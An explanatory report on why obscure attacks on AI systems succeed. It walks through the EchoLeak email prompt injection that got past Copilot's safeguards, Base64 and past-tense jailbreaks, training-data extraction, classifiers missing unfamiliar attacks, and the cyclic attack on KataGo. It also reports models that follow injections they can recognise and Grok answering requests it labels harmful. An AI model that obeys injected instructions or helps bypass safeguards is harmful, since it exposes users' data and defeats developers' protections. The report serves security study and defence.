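# Why little-known attacks on AI systems work, and what secrecy about them is worth

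## What it means for an attack on an AI system to be little known

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make it do something that its developer or owner meant to prevent, such as hand over a confidential file or explain how to build a weapon. Some attacks succeed partly because hardly anyone knows about them. The developer has not trained the system against them, and the people who run it are not looking for them.

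EchoLeak is a well-documented case. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found that they could steal confidential data from a company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, by sending one of its employees an email. The employee did not have to click anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked. The email contained instructions for Copilot, phrased as an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and wrote confidential data into a web address in its reply. The employee's software then fetched that address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier that screened for such instructions, a filter that removed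 outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that limited which sites an answer could load content from.

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw privately and published nothing until 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had deployed a fix. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and allows time for a repair before publishing. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss said that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. He said that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May, and that five months was very slow for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected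 no customers. The vulnerability record published by GCVE (2025) likewise lists exploitation as "none" three days after the disclosure.

Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral write that before it, people largely regarded such attacks as theoretical. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Both can be right, because the general method was old but the particular chain of steps through Copilot's safeguards was new. In this report, "attack technique" means a reusable method of making an AI system misbehave, as distinct from a particular prompt or input that uses it. A new use of a widely known technique can still be unexpected.

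### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial examples

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Developers train models to follow instructions but also to refuse harmful ones, and jailbreaks exploit the gap between those two aims, according to Kumari's *AI jailbreak*. A user might recast the forbidden request as role-play, disguise it with odd spellings, or work up to it over several innocent-looking exchanges. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, in The Indian Express, reports that researchers in Italy used poetic language to get past the safety controls of 31 AI systems. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain.

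In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. The victim is usually the user. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a language model to screen CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it. EchoLeak was a prompt injection that could steal data.

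Adversarial examples are older than either and don't require language. An attacker takes an input that a machine-learning system handles correctly, such as a photograph, and alters it slightly until the system gets it wrong. The attacker often calculates which small changes will shift the system's output the most. A person may see no difference between the two photographs. The same approach works on malware detectors, spam filters and chatbots. For chatbots, the altered input can be a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader.

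For all of these, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's aim. Developers defend a model either by training it further or by adding a safety classifier (also called a guard model), a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Microsoft's screen for injected instructions was one such classifier. Attackers prepare a static attack in advance and use it unchanged on every system, whereas they design and adjust an adaptive attack to get past a particular defence. EchoLeak was adaptive because each step was designed to get past a specific safeguard in Copilot.

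### Four ways for an attack to be unknown

Calling an attack little known most obviously means that few attackers know the technique. Even a simple technique can be little known. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, published in November 2023, describes how researchers got the chatbot to print passages memorised from its training data, including a real email address and phone number. The attack relied on word repetition, and the researchers themselves called it "kind of silly". In its strongest form, more than 5% of the output consisted of long passages copied word for word from the training data. A hundred million people used ChatGPT every week, yet as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had noticed the problem. Other techniques stay little known because people keep them secret. The Indian Express reports that some people who discover a new jailbreak hoard it so that AI companies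 will not close the loophole.

Sometimes the developer is instead the one who does not know about the attack. One of the ChatGPT researchers first saw the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, the team understood what it had found on 31 July, and OpenAI received a draft of the paper on 30 August. For that last month, a handful of people had a working attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI did not know about. In ordinary software, a flaw that attackers can use before its maker knows of it or has a fix is called a zero-day. Because this definition includes flaws that the maker knows about but has not fixed, EchoLeak remained a zero-day for months after Microsoft learned of it.

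The people who deploy or use a system may also not know about an attack on it. OpenAI's customers learned of the extraction attack 90 days after OpenAI did. Such a delay gives the developer time to fix the flaw, but if no fix comes, users remain exposed without knowing it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* describes an August 2026 attack on Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in which a web page carries encrypted instructions that the chatbot decrypts and follows. Grok's developer had known since June, and Grok was still leaking users' data when the story came out. Deployers can also be unfamiliar with a whole class of attacks. David C, for example, finds that even experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well.

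Last, the defence's training data may contain no examples of the technique. This doesn't depend on who knows about the technique. A developer can read about a new jailbreak today and keep running a classifier whose training included nothing like it. Conversely, a training set gathered from the web may include examples of a trick that no one at the company has heard of. Copilot's classifier looks like a case of missing examples. According to Reddy and Gujral, it would have flagged an email that bluntly told Copilot to disregard its instructions, yet it missed a similar demand written like an office memo. That could be because it was trained mostly on blunt attacks, or because its makers had set it to be lenient so that it wouldn't block genuine office mail.

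The table takes three of these attacks at particular moments.

| Attack and moment | Attackers at large | Developer | Deployers and users | Examples in the defence's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-repetition attack on ChatGPT, mid-August 2023 | No sign that they knew | Did not know | Did not know | Probably none |
| The same attack, October 2023 | No sign that they knew | Knew | Did not know | Unclear; OpenAI could by then have added some |
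| EchoLeak, March 2025 | Knew the general method; no sign that they knew this chain | Knew | Did not know | Probably few like the disguised email |
| Encrypted instructions against Grok, July 2026 | Unclear | Knew | Did not know | Unclear, and of little help to a filter that does not decrypt |

The table doesn't include the most dangerous combination, in which attackers know about an attack and the developer does not. Its absence is little evidence of how common that situation is, because all three timelines come from researchers who reported what they had found, and people who keep jailbreaks secret do not publish dates.

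### Keeping a key, a design or an attack secret

Obscurity is protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works or how to attack it. Cryptographers were arguing about it long before computers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, which set out six principles for secure military communication. The one now named after him is that a system must not depend on its own secrecy, so that no harm follows if the enemy steals it. Only the key, a short piece of information that the sender and receiver share and can change, has to stay secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) follows the idea from Kerckhoffs to the American mathematician Claude Shannon, who put it more bluntly: "the enemy knows the system".

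The principle rests on the fact that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. The key's owners can pick another and keep using the same machine. A design is the same in every copy of the product and hard to change, and outsiders can often work it out by experiment, as Aim did with Copilot in about three months. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a good design makes an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on it as the main protection.

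Keeping an attack secret is different, because the defender may not be the one who holds the secret. A finder who doesn't tell the developer can keep using the flaw, while a finder who tells only the developer gives them time to repair it. Neither kind of secrecy can prevent rediscovery, the independent finding of an attack or flaw that someone else already knows. Hall and colleagues point out that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, which exists whether or not anyone hides the particular attack that exposed it. Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) describes a similar kind of secrecy in what it sets apart as concealment systems, such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message. Invisible ink is useless once the enemy thinks to look for it, but a secret attack can remain useful for a while after the developer learns of it, because the developer still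 has to find a repair that works.

Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that the defender can confine the secrecy to a key, and a chatbot's safeguards have no obvious key. They consist of the model's learned behaviour and perhaps a separate classifier. Neither has a small part that the developer could replace after a leak while leaving the rest unchanged. This makes Shannon's assumption hard for AI developers to adopt and makes it tempting for them to rely on obscurity.

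### Repairing a program and repairing a model

David C explains the difference between the two kinds of repair by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, one of the best-understood flaws in ordinary software. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a database command into a field on a web form, such as the name field, and a badly written site runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. SQL injection goes back nearly 30 years and peaked around 2010, and websites now rarely suffer from it. The repair removes a specified fault, and an engineer can check that it is gone.

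A language model has no equivalent place to separate instructions from data. It takes all the text so far, whoever wrote it, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can train it to give less weight to instructions in documents, mark which text is data, or add a classifier. These measures make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but none rules it out. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do.

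Repairing a model therefore changes how often attacks succeed. Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both prompts and answers, on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and Kumari reports that the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. That still leaves about 440 successes in 10,000 attempts. The average could mean that every prompt gets through about one time in 23, in which case an attacker only has to keep trying. It could also mean that 440 particular prompts get through every time and the rest never do, in which case an attacker needs one of those 440. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a model's output can vary when someone repeats a prompt. The figure covers only the prompts in the test, and a jailbreak that nobody thought to include could have any success rate.

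Software engineers also make repairs that block an attack without fixing the underlying flaw. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* calls the flaw a vulnerability and an attack that uses it an exploit. A firewall that drops every request containing a suspicious database command stops one exploit but leaves the vulnerability, which the site's programmers can still fix by using a parameterised query. OpenAI could similarly filter out word-repetition prompts, but the memorised text would remain in the model for other techniques to extract, and nobody has an equivalent fix for that. Even the narrow repair may not have reached every version of the model. In the test reported in The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, OpenAI's own service no longer switched from repeating a word to producing other text, but a version of the same model on Microsoft's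 Azure cloud still did. The tester could not confirm that this text came from the training data.

Most AI products have ordinary code around the model, and engineers can patch that code in the ordinary way. Willison warns of the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An engineer who removes any one of the three with a fixed rule blocks this route to theft, however persuasive the attacker's text is. Reddy and Gujral describe changes of this type to Copilot, which now strips embedded images and certain links from incoming outside material. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, though it may then ignore mail that its user wanted it to read. These rules also cover only the routes that someone has thought of. In August 2026, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix, SC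 Media mentioned a new attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a secret input led the assistant to give away a password.

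## Why defences miss attacks they were not trained on

Nobody can list every harmful request in advance, so a chatbot has to learn from examples what to refuse. In pretraining, the model learns languages, writing styles, file formats and codes by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. The developer then trains it on a much smaller collection of conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Training on each of those pairs adjusts the model's internal numbers so that a refusal becomes more likely after similar text. In a common variant, people or another model rank several answers to the same request, and further training makes the preferred answers more likely.

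The developer cannot specify which requests a model will treat as similar to its training examples. If nearly all the harmful examples are plain requests in English, the model could learn to refuse harmful requests in general, or only those in plain English. Both rules fit the examples equally well, and they lead to different behaviour only when someone makes a harmful request in another form.

This problem is usually called mismatched generalization, a name that comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* argued that pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its refusals do not extend to. Its main example was Base64, a standard way to write data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read Base64 in pretraining, but safety training probably included few harmful requests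 written in it. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused a plain-English request for help with vandalism but answered the same request in Base64.

Wei and colleagues also proposed a second cause, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts the researchers tried, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. That total does not show how much each cause contributed. The researchers could not inspect the safety data, so they had to infer what it lacked. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood.

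If the account is right, making models larger will not solve the problem and could make it worse. A model that learns another code in pretraining can follow harmful requests written in it until its safety training covers that code too.

### Asking in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a much smaller change to a request than encoding it in Base64. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did the thing in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. One rewording raised that to 57%, and up to 20 rewordings raised it to 88%. With up to 20 rewordings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% and Llama-3 8B from 0% to 27%. GPT-4 judged which answers were harmful. When Llama-3 70B judged them instead, GPT-4o's 88% became 65%.

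In the same study, the researchers tried to fix this weakness by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, then tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero. The model had learned to refuse past-tense requests that were not among its examples, which is good evidence that its earlier refusal training had failed to cover the past-tense form rather than the topics. However, it now also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. With a 2% share, it refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still worked 24% of the time.

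An unusual tense alone does not explain the result, because the future tense worked less well than the past in a control experiment. Its success rate was only 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may have contained more requests about future or hypothetical events. Alternatively, the models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

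Results from OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, give some support to the second explanation. The past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview. In the successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning typically included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. The answers were often vaguer than an attacker would want, so these success rates overstate the danger.

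All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have been able to read about the attack since July 2024, and the fix is simple, so the 88% is not an estimate for current chatbots.

### Safety classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

A safety classifier also learns from examples. Its developer collects attacks and harmless prompts, labels them, and trains the classifier to give the attacks higher scores. The operator then chooses a threshold and blocks every prompt that scores above it. Since most traffic is harmless, the threshold has to be high enough to block few harmless prompts. To allow 1% false alarms, the operator could run 1,000 harmless prompts through the classifier and set the threshold so that only ten score above it.

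A test will overstate how well a classifier works if variants of one attack appear in both the training data and the test data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection classifiers, avoids this by putting all paraphrases and disguised versions of an attack in the same set, either training or test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study from the security company Zenity, went further and held back whole datasets. It used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text to train simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models. It repeated the training with a different dataset left out each time and tested each classifier on the missing one.

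Fomin's main measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For classifiers that used Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.996 when training and test data came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they did not. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 25 points, depending on the dataset. The gap arose partly because six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a sample came from. Another classifier could identify the dataset 96.6% of the time. But the gap also appeared in datasets that mixed attacks with harmless text, so this shortcut cannot explain all of it.

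*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) found that classifiers trained on one jailbreak dataset often flagged harmless prompts and missed harmful ones when tested on others. One classifier flagged 47% of harmless prompts and missed 17% of harmful ones. The paper's own method flagged fewer harmless prompts (33%) but missed more harmful ones (26%).

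For prompt injection, the differences can be much larger. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers on three benchmarks. BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and programming answers. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate assistants that use tools such as a calendar or a shop's database, and in both, the classifier screens what the tools return. The table gives the share of injections that four of the classifiers caught, each at a 1% false-alarm rate.

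| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, ranked first of the fifteen classifiers on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. A company that chose it for its BIPIA score and used it to protect a tool-using assistant would have had almost no protection against AgentDojo's attacks. All the attacks in the study were static, so an attacker who adapted to a particular classifier would probably succeed more often.

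### How an average hides the gap

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The new prompts made up only a tenth of the test, so the model would still have scored 82% overall if it had misclassified all of them.

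Average scores can also suggest that a model is worse at catching new attacks when it isn't. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B scored 51.1% on the public prompts and 24.8% on the new ones. The model approves nearly everything, which raised its score on the public set because about 500 of those prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. On harmful prompts alone, Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of each set. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, so most of its gap remains.

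Even that gap is not due to novelty alone, because Young's new prompts were also subtler. They often placed the request in a plausible business or research setting, whereas many of the public ones stated the harm outright. Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into the guard models' training data but says the study cannot prove it.

A high AUC can also hide a gap in detection. Suppose every attack of a certain type scores higher than 95% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 5%. The AUC for that type is 0.95, but at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the classifier catches none of the attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in four classifiers that read a model's internal activity, using four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. In some cases, they found a high AUC but a low detection rate for a particular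 family. The thresholds also transferred badly. One classifier's threshold, set on tidy sample instructions to give 5% false alarms, flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users of a chatbot.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Go shows what happens when developers do train against a new attack and the attackers respond. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found.

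Researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, to play only against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers wrote a rule that prevented this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it learned what they named the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

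KataGo looks ahead before it moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97% of games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it didn't win these games by playing Go well.

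Humans could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same technique to beat several other leading Go programs. The adversary's particular way of carrying it out did not transfer well. After training only on KataGo, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of those programs.

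In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used little search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that same version playing at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the adversary. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was the cause of the weakness.

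| Defence | Original cyclic adversary | A newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023 version) | Never wins | Wins 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rarely wins | Wins 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | Wins 2.5% at 512 visits | Wins 78% at 65,536 visits |

The successful adversaries in the table all used variants of the cyclic attack, with rings of different sizes or different stones inside them. Humans find these variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn them more or less separately. Another adversary found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developers added examples of this attack and of newer cyclic ones in February 2024. Another cyclic adversary then beat the May version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

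The defences did increase the resources needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. KataGo is an imperfect parallel to a chatbot, because it has no refusals and its weakness is in how well it plays. Still, its developers could generate as many examples of the attack as they liked, in a game with a clear winner, and KataGo remained vulnerable to variations on the same idea.

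### Separating novelty from difficulty

An attack may get past a classifier because the training data contained nothing like it, or because it would be hard to recognise after any amount of training. Most of the comparisons above do not separate these causes, and neither does *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which reports support for mismatched generalization. It combined attack techniques that a model could resist individually, but a combination is both less familiar and more complicated than a single technique.

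One part of Liu's study separates them better. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench's shop database, but only as short standalone prompts. Inside the database records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of injections that used those instructions and 55.8% of injections that used the other nine, so training on the instructions had not helped. In the main test on BIPIA, the attack instructions were new to PIGuard but the surrounding emails and tables were of a familiar kind, and it caught 95.1%. Nine unfamiliar instructions are a small sample, but the results fit the prediction of mismatched generalization that the form of the input matters more than the wording of the attack.

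*BrowseSafe++* (2026) kept the injection identical and changed only how the web page was presented to the classifier. The share of attacks caught fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points when the page was in Markdown, a simple text format. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B caught essentially none of the jailbreaks in three test sets. Many of these were crude demands to ignore earlier instructions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the misses. The model's 14 categories of harmful content did not include attempts to manipulate a chatbot.

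An attack can be both unfamiliar to a system and hard for it to learn, as the cyclic attack was for the Go program KataGo. People find cyclic positions easy and can explain the defence to a beginner. The positions were new to KataGo at first, but even after extensive training on them, it still misjudged variants.

New attacks can also fail. Attack strings optimised on another model succeeded on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, and some of Tseng and colleagues' new adversaries stopped improving before they could beat KataGo at high search. Classifiers sometimes do very well on attacks absent from their training. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), researchers repeatedly withheld one of four attack families from training, and their classifier caught an average of 99.98% of the withheld attacks with no false alarms.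 All four families aim to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, so they may resemble each other closely. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers more varied attacks on models that accept images. Its classifier was trained without examples of specific attacks and still averaged an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.98, though that does not show how many attacks it would catch at a strict threshold. Published attacks are probably more successful than new ideas in general, because researchers have little reason to write up failures.

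### Whether broader training or reasoning helps

Training on the right kind of input can narrow the gap considerably. The Horizon-Labs classifier was trained on documents and tool outputs that contained planted instructions. Liu searched those sources for attack text from all three benchmarks and found none, yet the classifier was the best of the fifteen on both AgentDojo and τ-bench. It still missed most of the BIPIA attacks.

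Better coverage of one family of jailbreaks can worsen coverage of others, as Tehabsim and colleagues found when they changed the mix of examples that a classifier uses for comparison. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including giving some samples more weight in training, but none closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a classifier that researchers kept retraining caught only a quarter as many unfamiliar machine-generated attacks as a monitor designed to isolate the manipulative part of a prompt.

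A general-purpose language model can also act as the classifier, without a collection of attacks to train on. Liu gave Llama 3.1 8B the user's request and a tool's output and asked whether the output was trying to make the assistant do something else. The model caught 55.3% of the injections on AgentDojo, which did not exist when the model's training data ended, and 78.3% on τ-bench. It caught 8.3% on BIPIA, possibly because the question was about unwanted actions and many BIPIA attacks only try to change the answer.

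Giving a model more computation when it runs has had mixed results as a defence. Extra search cut one new adversary's win rate against the Go program KataGo from 81% at 512 search visits per move to 4% at 4,096, but other adversaries kept winning against much more search. o1-mini and o1-preview still answered most harmful requests reworded in the past tense, though reasoning made the answers less useful.

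Models can also recognise an attack and still follow it. In *BrowseSafe++*, fifteen models carried out tasks on web pages containing injections, and in a separate test were asked whether each page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection in the separate test. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did both on about 20% of pages and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on about 2%. Mismatched generalization does not explain these failures well, because the models could identify the attacks. Competing objectives may explain them better, since each model was also trying to complete a task.

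## Why publicly known attacks also keep working

Some published attacks keep working for years, even though developers could add them to their training data, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason attacks work. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Fortune (2025) reported that every one succeeded. According to TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*, Alex Polyakov, who runs a security company, told WIRED that many of the jailbreaks that worked on R1 had been public for years.

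DeepSeek's later models had the same problem. In May 2026, Pelrine reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro. Unfamiliarity does not explain this failure well, because DeepSeek could presumably have included the prompt in V4-Pro's safety training. Either it did not, or the training did not work.

### Old techniques in new combinations

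FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, ran a larger test. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, plus a few of their own. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by placing it in a fictional document. Another 21 strengthen an attack, 17 change the form of the request (such as by encoding it), and 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

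The researchers combined these into more than 100 million possible attacks. They used 1,500 static attacks, 1,000 picked at random and 500 more put together by an experienced tester.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it succeeded on half of those, on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

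| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

Most of the techniques were public, so Grok and Gemini cannot have failed mainly because their developers did not know about them. Novelty may have helped some of the attacks, because the combinations were new and the researchers adapted published prompts, expecting developers to have blocked the best-known ones. But the combinations were just as new to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models resisted them all.

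Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful help without a jailbreak. When the researchers sent each request ten times with no attack, it did so at least once on 15 of the 180 more technical requests. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so on one, and Fable 5 on none. Yet when the researchers asked Grok to label all 360 requests as harmful or harmless, it labelled only one harmless, though they counted a refusal to label a request as "harmful". So part of Grok's problem was that it answered requests it could recognise as harmful.

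The costs in the table are the total spent on random attacks against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, with near-copies counted separately. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one and confirm that it was reliable, with an allowance for near-copies. This stricter estimate was between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology, where the random search found none. For Grok in the cyber domain, the stricter estimate of $206 is more than eight times the $24 given in FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

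Both measures cover only the charges for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software for combining techniques. According to the summary, anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a search engine. Building the software would take longer, though an attacker with some experience might not need it. The expert's attacks were far more successful than the random ones, mainly because the expert kept to a small set of techniques that tend to work.

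### What "none found" means

Universal jailbreaks may exist even though a search of 1,000 random combinations found none. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a search of that size would still find none about one time in 20. There are more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist. The $14,000 estimate uses the same reasoning, so it is a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak by this kind of random search, and someone with a better method could spend much less.

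The automated grading may also have hidden some jailbreaks. People who checked a sample of 600 answers by hand found that the graders had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of successes throughout the biology tests, a jailbreak that worked on every request would have scored about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The absence of biology jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The graders rarely counted failures as successes, so the large counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

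Timm and colleagues also left adaptive attacks out of the test because running them against every request would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. For example, the leaderboard's search found no universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found one in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

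Even so, the two models that held up resisted hundreds of attacks that worked on their competitors. Their developers have blocked many low-effort, well-known attacks, which is worth doing even if a skilled attacker can still break the models.

### Results for newer models

Newer models are not always safer. The random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for its predecessor, Grok 4.3, although the number that the expert's attacks produced in biology fell from ten to zero. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, found a similar decline with a different test. Between those two versions, Grok fell from 70.28 to 45.20 on the F5 Labs security index, where higher is better. The newer score was the lowest of any model listed in August 2026, compared with 98.01 for Claude Fable 5.

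A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gives Grok 4.7 a score of 93.31. If the index measures roughly what FAR.AI measured, SpaceXAI fixed most of the weakness within a few versions, so its rivals were not the only companies able to solve the problem. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, though this is OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

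Models also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to prompt injection. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. iAfrica reported rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even the highest of these rates does not require a very effective prompt, because if the 15 attempts were independent, each would need only about a 17% chance of success.

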